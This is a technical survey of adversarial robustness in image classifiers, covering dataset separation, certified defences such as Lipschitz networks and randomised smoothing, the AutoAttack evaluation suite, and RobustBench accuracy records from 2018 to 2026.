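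Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances directly. For each training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest such ℓ∞ distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212. Attacks with a budget of 8/255 can make two images meet only if they are within about 0.062 of each other, less than a third of that distance. The smallest distance between a test image and a differently labelled training image was 0.220. In MNIST, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images was 0.737, which leaves a gap even at a budget of 0.3. In SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it was 0.094 after the researchers removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

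They also proved that such separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose any two possible images from different classes are more than 2r apart, and the classifier chooses the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a cat picture by at most r, it is still within r of a cat and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". If whole classes were 0.212 apart, this classifier would be perfectly robust at budgets up to about 27/255.

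The theorem covers every image that could belong to a class, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that any closer pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test set. But random samples in high dimensions are far apart even when their classes overlap. Tsipras and colleagues constructed such a task to prove a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With 10,000 weak features and tens of thousands of examples, the closest two inputs with different labels would still be about 4 apart in ℓ∞, while an attacker needs a perturbation of only 0.12. The test that Yang and colleagues used would therefore find these overlapping classes well separated.

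The measurements therefore show that a classifier could be perfectly robust on the images in these datasets. They are much weaker evidence about new images. A test image can be 0.22 away from every wrong class and even farther from the nearest training image of its own class, so copying the label of the nearest training image would give the wrong answer. People can still recognise most images after an attack at these budgets, which is better evidence that the classes are separate.

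Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off seen in practice to training methods. The most robust methods they tested, including adversarial training, produced models that did much better on training images than on test images, with or without an attack. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for two of these methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that work on new images, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' result that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning.

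### Two meanings of "concentrated"

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They considered attackers with an ℓ2 budget of ε, and inputs with n values that lie inside a ball of radius 1. If some classifier has an error of at most δ under attack, then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of its members lies in a region with a volume of at most

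C · exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of the whole region to which the classifier gives that class's label.

A member of the class is safe from attack only if it lies at least ε inside the border of this larger region. In high dimensions, nearly all of a shape's volume is close to its surface. Removing a layer of thickness ε leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume, and the safe members must lie in what remains.

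Every possible CIFAR-10 picture is within an ℓ2 distance of 27.7 from uniform mid-grey, so rescaling the pictures to fit a ball of radius 1 reduces the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to 0.018. At that budget, the safe members occupy at most about one part in 10²⁴ of the volume that the classifier assigns to the class. This is less demanding than it sounds, because restricting just 80 of a picture's 3,072 values to the lower half of their range shrinks the cube of possible pictures by about the same factor.

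Pal and colleagues call a class concentrated if most of its members lie in a tiny volume. "Concentration of measure" means almost the opposite, that nearly every input is close to any region that isn't tiny. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have strong concentration of measure, but they are not concentrated in Pal and colleagues' sense because they are spread as thinly as possible. The 2018 theorems rely on concentration of measure, but when Shafahi and colleagues warn that their bounds may fail for concentrated data, they mean data packed into a small volume.

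Data can also have both properties. Suppose all images were spread evenly over a sphere of 1,000 dimensions within the 3,072-dimensional space. They would take up no volume, yet nearly every image would be close to any region that covers half the sphere. If two classes each occupied half of the sphere, no classifier could be robust.

Small volume is therefore not enough, and the classes must also be separated. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists under a stronger condition. Each class must have a region that contains all but a share δ of its members, and at most a share γ of its members may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. The classifier assigns each region's label to every point within ε of it, except where these expanded areas overlap. Its error under attack is at most δ + γ.

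They used an example on the sphere to show how the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues can fail to limit robustness on such data. One class occupies a small cap within a distance of 0.1 of a pole, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Points in the first class are distributed so that all distances from the pole between 0 and 0.1 are equally likely. This makes the density infinite at the pole, so the theorem's guarantee is vacuous. A classifier whose boundary follows the edge of the cap classifies every clean input correctly.

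An attacker with a budget of 0.018 can push 18% of the first class over that classifier's border, and one with a budget of 0.1 can push all of it. Pal and colleagues obtained much better robustness by packing the two classes around opposite poles. If each class fills its own hemisphere, with all distances from its pole to the equator equally common, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 succeeds on only about 6% of inputs. If the classes instead spread evenly over the same two hemispheres in 3,072 dimensions, that attacker succeeds against the same classifier on nearly all inputs.

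It is uncertain whether photographs satisfy the stronger condition. Pal and colleagues argue that photographs probably do, because a small change to a picture of a dog does not make it look like a cat. They add that the regions may be so complicated that finding a robust classifier is computationally hard.

They did build such a classifier for the special case in which each class lies close to its own low-dimensional flat surface. The classifier approximates a new picture by combining a few training pictures, then takes a majority vote among their labels. Its answer provably stays the same within a region around the picture, and this region includes large changes in some directions. The method was about 97% accurate on a small sample of MNIST digits. For CIFAR-10, the researchers first had to convert the pictures into features computed by another network, and they left open whether small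 changes to a picture can disrupt those features.

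## Certified defences and their own limits, 2018 to 2026

The measurements on image datasets suggest only that robust classifiers can exist, whereas a certified defence provides one, at least for some images. RobustBench lists a five-layer network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020) with a certified accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Robustness therefore remains in doubt for only about 40 of the 10,000 test images, and no future attack within that bound can reduce the network's accuracy below 32.24%.

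If "work" means keeping some images safe, this network is a counterexample to the claim that no defence can work at 8/255. But it is a poor classifier, labelling only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, while the best adversarially trained networks keep about 74% accuracy under attack. This gap may exist because the networks that suit a proof are less robust, or because the more robust networks are too hard to prove anything about, and there is evidence for both.

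*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes robust models from certifiable ones. A model is robust if no small change to the input can alter its answer, and certifiable if someone can compute a proof of this. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. A network can also resist attacks but be hard to certify. Melis and colleagues trained a network adversarially and measured 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but a leading verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. Low certified accuracy can therefore reflect the limits of a proof method, as can several impossibility results about certification.

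### Interval bounds and convex relaxations

Exact verification can take exponential time, so many verifiers compute a region that is certain to contain every output the attacker could cause, and check that larger region instead. The simplest method is interval bound propagation:

1. Replace each pixel value x with the range from x − ε to x + ε.
2. For each unit in the next layer, work out the lowest and highest values that its weighted sum could take.
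3. Apply the unit's activation function to both ends of that range. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone.
4. Repeat up to the last layer, which gives a range for the score of each class.
5. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, the image is safe.

The ranges are usually too wide because the method ignores how values vary together. Suppose two units copy a pixel whose value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third unit subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but the interval method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. The excess width grows from layer to layer.

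Convex relaxations keep track of some of these links. They treat weighted sums exactly and replace the bent line of each ReLU with a convex region that contains it. If the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the region is a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). A ReLU with an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but the triangle allows anything from 0 to 0.5. Because the regions are convex, finding the worst output they allow is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

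In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much tighter convex relaxations could improve verification if the network is still relaxed one layer at a time. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but this hardly narrowed the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. The limit they found is experimental. A verifier can avoid this limit by treating the negative and positive inputs of a ReLU as separate cases, each of which is exactly linear, but every split can double the number of cases.

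Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This too is a limit on the method of proof, since the network may still satisfy the requirement and a different verifier may be able to show it.

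Developers can reduce the problem by training a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. This certified training lowers the worst-case loss that the bounds allow, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked images. Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter bounds consistently gives worse results than training with crude intervals, even though tighter bounds would be expected to help. One explanation they cite is that tighter relaxations make the loss change more abruptly, so it is harder to minimise.

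Their own method, AD-CERT, combines intervals with attacks. A student network learns to give the same answers on attacked images as an adversarially trained teacher gives on clean ones, while interval bounds on the student's scores add a second term to the loss. At 8/255, the results for a teacher and a student of the same design were:

| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
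|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

Making the student's robustness provable lowered its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on clean inputs and 5 points under attack. The teacher and student used the same data and network design, so the student's lower robustness comes from the training method, unless a better attack reduces the teacher's accuracy to the student's level.

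The networks used with these methods have also stayed small. Certified training at this scale typically uses a seven-layer network, and *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) describes test networks with about a million parameters or fewer.

### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

Another approach is to build a network whose Lipschitz constant L is known from the start. If L is measured in ℓ2, an attacker who changes the input by a length r can move the list of class scores by a length of at most L·r. Suppose the top score leads the runner-up by a margin m. The shortest move that closes the gap lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, which has a length of m/√2. No change to the input can alter the answer if it is shorter than

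m / (√2 · L)

If L = 1 and the top two scores are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", the certified radius is 0.35. Computing it takes one run of the network.

A large margin does not guarantee a large certified radius unless the Lipschitz constant L is small. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with a limited Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of 0.24.

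Most ordinary feed-forward networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on it. But if each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the bound is 1,024, even if no change to the input is doubled by every layer. Developers therefore aim for layers that preserve distances by using orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect their input. They also train with a loss that rewards large margins.

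Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to two billion. They updated each matrix by a small rotation, which leaves it orthogonal. They computed the rotation with a short formula that is accurate for small rotations, and corrected the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. They also dropped convolutions, the operations that most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. They proved that a convolution acting on one channel at a time preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one pixel instead.

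This approach does not fit every design, because attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A common way to estimate a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues exploited faults in a published certifier. It certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. Such faults can be fixed, and Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Attacking a certified model is still worthwhile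 until someone has checked the program as well as the theorem.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing puts no conditions on the network. It turns any base classifier into a new, smoothed one:

1. Make many copies of the input and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Run the base classifier on each noisy copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can move before the winner can change. If the top label has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

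R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If the base classifier labels 99% of noisy copies "cat", the runner-up has at most 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.5, which is half the range from black to white, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or 1.16.

The guarantee is calculated for the worst base classifier that fits these votes. An attacker's change shifts all the noisy copies in the same direction. The worst classifier's wrong answers all lie beyond a flat border at right angles to that direction, because the shift then carries as many copies as possible across. For a change of length r, the share of "cat" votes falls to Φ(2.33 − r/0.5). At a length of 1, "cat" still gets 63% of the votes, and at about 1.16 it gets half.

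Concentration of measure gives the same number for attacks on the base classifier, which is wrong on 1% of the noisy copies. An attacker who could alter each copy separately could make it wrong on at least half of them with changes no longer than 1.16. But the attacker has to choose one change before the system draws the noise, and a single change shorter than 1.16 can't make the base classifier wrong on half the copies. The smoothed classifier can therefore be robust even though its base classifier is easy to fool on almost any individual copy.

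Cohen and colleagues also proved that their formula is the best possible using only the vote shares. For every change longer than R, some base classifier gives the same vote shares on the original input but a different winner on the changed one. A particular network may still be robust well beyond R, and someone who knows more about it than its vote shares might be able to show this.

In practice the exact vote shares are unknown, so the certifier estimates them from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the true share might be slightly below 100%, which caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ. Adding copies raises this cap very slowly. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds and only 100 copies. With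 100 copies, the classifier declined to answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close to decide. An attacker can deliberately cause more close votes.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. Clean accuracy fell from 67% to 57% to 44% across these radii, because larger radii needed noisier copies of each image. They tested 500 images, so the sampling error is about two percentage points. At the time, no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

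### Smoothing and ℓ∞ attackers

If an ℓ∞ attacker moves each of n values by ε, the change has ℓ2 length ε√n, so a certificate with ℓ2 radius R covers ℓ∞ changes of up to R/√n. For a radius of 1.16, this is about 5.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values. On a 224×224 photograph with 150,528 values, it is 0.76/255, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

Covering changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value of that photograph would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples and the radius capped at 3.8σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. CIFAR-10 images are easier to certify, with a required radius of 1.74, but at σ = 0.5 the base classifier would still have to be right on all but about one in 4,000 noisy copies.

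Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a limit on this hope. Suppose some noise distribution guarantees robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of ε for every possible base classifier, on all inputs where the top label leads by more than δ. Then the average squared noise per value must be at least

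(ε²n/800) · (1 − δ)/δ²

If the guarantee covers even a base classifier built to detect the attacker's shift, shifted noise must be almost indistinguishable from unshifted noise. An ℓ∞ attacker can make shifts of length roughly ε√n in at least n/2 mutually perpendicular directions. To hide all of these shifts, the noise must be spread widely in each of those directions, so the noise added to each value has to grow with √n.

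The theorem describes how the required noise grows with image size better than it describes how much noise is required. For a budget of 8/255 and leads of more than 50 percentage points, the formula requires a typical noise level of only 0.09 per value on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.6 for Gaussian noise. On a 224×224 photograph, the figures are 0.61 and 18. In principle, some other noise could therefore be about thirty times weaker than Gaussian noise and still satisfy the theorem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) makes a large improvement over Gaussian noise less likely. It shows that when the noise in each value is independent and follows the same distribution, the certificate depends on the dimension in much the same way as it does for Gaussian noise.

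Both results limit the robustness that smoothing can certify, but they don't limit the actual robust accuracy of smoothed models or of models in general. The phrase "for every possible base classifier" is also important, because a developer needs a guarantee for only one classifier.

A developer can also avoid much of the growth simply by shrinking a 224×224 photograph to 32×32, averaging blocks of 7×7 pixels, and then applying smoothing to the small picture. Changing every original pixel by at most ε changes every average by at most ε, so a certificate of 5.35/255 for the small picture also holds for the large one. The drawback is that the classifier sees only the small picture. Blum and colleagues themselves suggest combining smoothing with a reduction in dimension.

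Their experiment supports this reading. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels wide to 48 and 64, and raised the noise in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. Certified accuracy at each ℓ∞ radius stayed about the same, presumably because neighbouring pixels in an enlarged picture repeat the same information and a network can average the noise away. The accuracy lost to the extra noise thus depends on how much fine detail the task needs. In their 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10, smoothing gave the best certified accuracy, 62.6%, at the small radius of 2/255.

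### Certified accuracy by 2026

The last column of this table converts each budget to the ℓ∞ change that the certificate covers, in steps of 1/255.

| Data and budget | Model | Clean | Certified | ℓ∞ steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Five-layer network on RobustBench (2020) | 44.7% | 32.2% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | AD-CERT (2026) | 53.7% | 35.8% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% | 8 |
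| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Smoothing, Blum and colleagues (2020) | 78.8% | 62.6% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | AD-CERT (2026) | 79.2% | 65.1% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters (2026) | 92.7% | 55.8% | 1.95 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters (2026) | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.09 |
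| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters (2026) | 41.0% | 22.4% | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 57% | 37% | 0.66 |

LipNeXt's 81.7% and SortNet's 40.4% aren't directly comparable, because they are for different kinds of change. LipNeXt's figure covers changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 36/255, or 0.14. SortNet's ℓ∞ budget lets every value in a CIFAR-10 picture move by up to 8/255, which can make a change twelve times as long. If values change in whole steps of 1/255, the ℓ2 attacker can alter at most 1,296 of the picture's 3,072 values, by one step each. In a 224×224 photograph, that would be less than 1% of the values. But the ℓ2 certificate covers some changes that the ℓ∞ one doesn't, such as moving a single value by 36 steps, so neither guarantee implies the other.

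LipNeXt's certificates at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 cover almost the same ℓ∞ changes as a certificate for 2/255. Its certified accuracy at that radius is 55.8%, below AD-CERT's 65.1% and the 62.6% that smoothing reached in 2020. A lower result is expected because Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt for ℓ2. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for ℓ2 budgets.

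Progress at 8/255 in ℓ∞ has been slow. The best model in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is SortNet, a specialised network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its certified accuracy is only eight percentage points above that of the five-layer network of 2020. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders at this budget. At 2/255, the gain over smoothing since 2020 is less than three percentage points.

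For ℓ2 budgets, the recent gains come from larger models and more data. On CIFAR-10 they are largest at the smallest radius. In 2025, the best CIFAR-10 network in the comparison by Hu and colleagues was BRONet, with 87.2% clean accuracy and 78.3% certified accuracy at 36/255. LipNeXt raised clean accuracy by 5.5 points and certified accuracy by 3.4 points at 36/255, but by only 1.3 points at 108/255. Both networks trained on extra generated images. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy, so the amount of data needed for further gains grows quickly.

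On ImageNet, LipNeXt reached 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 with two billion parameters. BRONet reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters, though it used generated images and LipNeXt did not. LipNeXt improved more clearly on clean accuracy, 57.0% against 52.3%, and on certified accuracy at the larger radius of 1, where the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had reached 14.2%. Doubling LipNeXt from one billion to two billion parameters added about one percentage point of certified accuracy at either radius.

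In 2019, smoothing reached 37% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, higher than LipNeXt's 22.4%. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing's certificates can be false and require thousands of runs of the network per image. The number of runs is a serious drawback for a system that must certify its answers quickly. The risk of false certificates seems less serious, because at a failure rate of 0.1%, at most ten in 10,000 should be false on average, and an attacker does not control the random noise that determines which ones.

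These figures also limit what a theorem about all classifiers can prove, if it counts errors in the same way. On ImageNet, no such theorem can put the best achievable accuracy against changes of ℓ2 length 1 below about 30%, after allowing for sampling error. The certificates are of little help against larger changes. Shafahi and colleagues illustrated their theorems with changes of length 10 on ImageNet, and even at length 3 Cohen and colleagues could certify only 12% of images.

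## Adversarial training on image benchmarks, 2018 to 2026

Adversarially trained networks have no proof of robustness, but the best of them keep about 75% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, up from 44% in 2018. That rise is real only if the attacks used to measure it are strong enough.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Many defences that later failed had passed a test with PGD, the multi-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of the misleading results to two features of that attack. Its step size is fixed, and its usual loss, cross-entropy, can lose its gradient when a network's scores are very large. They designed AutoAttack to avoid both problems without any tuning by the user. It combines four attacks:

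1. **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps twice as large as the budget. After 22 of its 100 steps, it checks whether at least three-quarters of them raised the loss. If not, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. Further checks follow at shorter intervals.
2. **Targeted APGD** runs the same search with a different loss, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
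3. **FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the most harmful change within the budget.
4. **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's output scores, so masking the gradient does not stop it.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

The loss in the second attack is a ratio of differences between class scores. In its basic form it is

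−(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If a network gives a cat picture scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "frog", the loss is −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so it is unaffected by the inflated scores that protected defensive distillation. The loss rises above zero exactly when another class scores higher than the correct one.

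A network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019) shows why testing a defence with one attack is not enough. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%, and the first attack lowered this only to 79.7%, because the network's large scores made the gradient vanish. The second attack lowered it to 41.2%, and all four attacks together lowered it to 40.2%.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 25 published CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Sixteen scored within six points of the accuracy their developers had reported. The other nine fell by more than 11 points, one of them from 31.4% to zero. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. The highest-scoring networks used variants of adversarial training, but using such a variant does not guarantee a high score. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019), for instance, had reported 58.6% for one network, which scored 29.4% under AutoAttack.

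### The rules of RobustBench

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack. They test the networks themselves, and ask developers for a public paper and a copy of the trained network. They exclude three kinds of defence:

- networks whose gradient is generally zero, such as those that round their inputs
- networks with a random component
- networks that run an optimisation before each answer

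Such defences can mask gradients, so each must be tested with its own attack. Croce and Hein's results support the second exclusion, that of networks with random components. In seven of nine tests of such networks, they found accuracy more than ten points below the reported figure. In a more recent case, described in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Kassis and colleagues broke defences that use an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it. Earlier tests of these defences had computed the gradient incorrectly and used too few random draws.

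The exclusions make the scores more reliable, but the leaderboard can't show whether an excluded defence works. Randomised smoothing is ineligible, for example, even though it comes with a certificate.

AutoAttack can still overestimate an eligible network's robustness, so RobustBench separately lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and ranks networks by that figure. The k-winners-take-all defence, which makes a network's output jump abruptly, showed the need for this. It had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Square Attack had lowered accuracy over ten points further than the gradient-based attacks, a sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

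### The CIFAR-10 record

In April 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for 8/255. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher score for a network that is not on that list. The table lists the successive records. WideResNets are a common design for image classifiers. The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth in layers, and the second is a multiplier for its width.

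| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
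| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 50 million generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Clean accuracy rose along with accuracy under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the two must conflict on some data, but if CIFAR-10 has such a limit, these networks had not reached it.

All of these networks still use adversarial training in roughly its 2018 form. The largest single gain came in 2019 from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, which added unlabelled photographs to the training data and used a classifier to label them. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem on training data had suggested this remedy.

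Some leaderboard entries differ in only one or two respects, which helps to separate the causes of later gains. The WideResNet-70-16 from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) scored 65.9% when trained with additional photographs and 57.1% without them. The smaller WideResNet-28-10 scored 62.8% with the photographs, so the larger network added about three points. Without the photographs, moving from a WideResNet-34-20 to the deeper WideResNet-70-16 added only 0.3 points.

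Two other improvements require very little extra computation. In weight averaging, the developer uses a running average of the network's weights over many training steps instead of the final weights. A pair of leaderboard entries from 2021, scoring 61.6% without averaging and 62.5% with it, suggests that it adds about one percentage point. In early stopping, the developer keeps the version of the network that did best on attacked images held back from training. This helps because robust accuracy on new images can fall as training continues.

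Since 2021, most of the gains have come with training on images from diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. These models were themselves trained on CIFAR-10's training images, so RobustBench does not count their output as extra data. Image quality seems to matter more than quantity. A WideResNet-70-16 scored 66.1% in 2021 with 100 million generated images, and 70.7% in 2023 with 50 million from a better generator, although other training details may also have differed.

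Wu and colleagues trained a smaller vision transformer with different shares of generated images and tested it with a 40-step PGD attack. Trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, it had 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 56.9% under attack. With 90% generated images, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on generated images alone gave almost the same result, so the real images added little once a generator had been trained on them. Their record also required very long training. The larger transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 72.2% after 2,000 epochs to 75.0% after 10,000.

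The best network on the leaderboard trained without additional images, real or generated, scored 58.1%. Better training and larger networks can therefore account for about 14 of the 30 points gained between 2018 and 2024, and the rest required more images.

Small networks have improved too. Fast adversarial training saves computation by using a one-step attack, but it can fail suddenly, as one-step training did in experiments by Mądry and colleagues. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a method that had failed in about half of its runs. With the safeguard, none of four runs failed, and an 18-layer network averaged 50.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.0% for the much larger 2018 network, which was trained with a seven-step attack. Multi-step training still does better on the small network but takes several times as much computation.

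### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, which leaves 500 per class. RobustBench's leading network for this dataset has 42.7% accuracy under attack at 8/255 and 75.2% clean accuracy. In 2019, the best entry had 28.4% accuracy under attack. Wu and colleagues reached 44.1%, with 82.5% clean accuracy.

The usual budget on ImageNet is 4/255, half that on CIFAR-10, so scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable. Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy for a network from 2019. By 2023, the best result had reached 59.6%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, raised it to 71.0%, with 83.9% clean accuracy, by training a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web.

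Training on so many images with full-strength attacks would have taken about 250 times as much computation as the previous record. Wang and colleagues needed only about 12 times as much, because they did most of the training on shrunken images with weaker attacks. They then trained briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller network, this second stage raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 39.3% to 52.5%. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the team trained the network to match each attacked image to its caption.

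They also found that a larger network helped more when it had more training data. When they trained only on ImageNet's usual 1.3 million images, moving from their large to their huge transformer raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points. With a version of ImageNet ten times as large, the same change raised it by 2.2 points.

A model with a billion parameters reached 71% at this budget, although Bubeck and Sellke's lowest estimate for a smooth fit to ImageNet was ten billion. This weakens their suggestion that networks had been too small to be robust on ImageNet. It does not contradict their theorem, which concerns only close fits to noisy labels.

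### How far to trust the scores

MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, 75.28%, but ranks second. It is added to a network that has already gone through adversarial training. For many of the network's internal signals, it replaces values close to the signal's average with the average itself. Small changes near the average then have no effect, which might stop an attack from building up but also removes the gradient there.

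An attacker can get round MeanSparse in the same way as the rounding defences of 2018. This attack lowered accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. The same happened with two other MeanSparse networks and with a network that added a neural ODE, a layer designed to be stable. For the neural ODE, the attacker computed the image changes on the original network and then used them against the network with the added layer.

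| Addition to an adversarially trained network | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (original from 2024) | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (original from 2023) | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Neural ODE layer, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

In every case the apparent gain disappeared, but most of the original network's robustness remained. Defences built on less robust networks lost all or nearly all of theirs. Four entries near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list have between 0% and 1.35% accuracy under attack, including one that had reported 32.3%.

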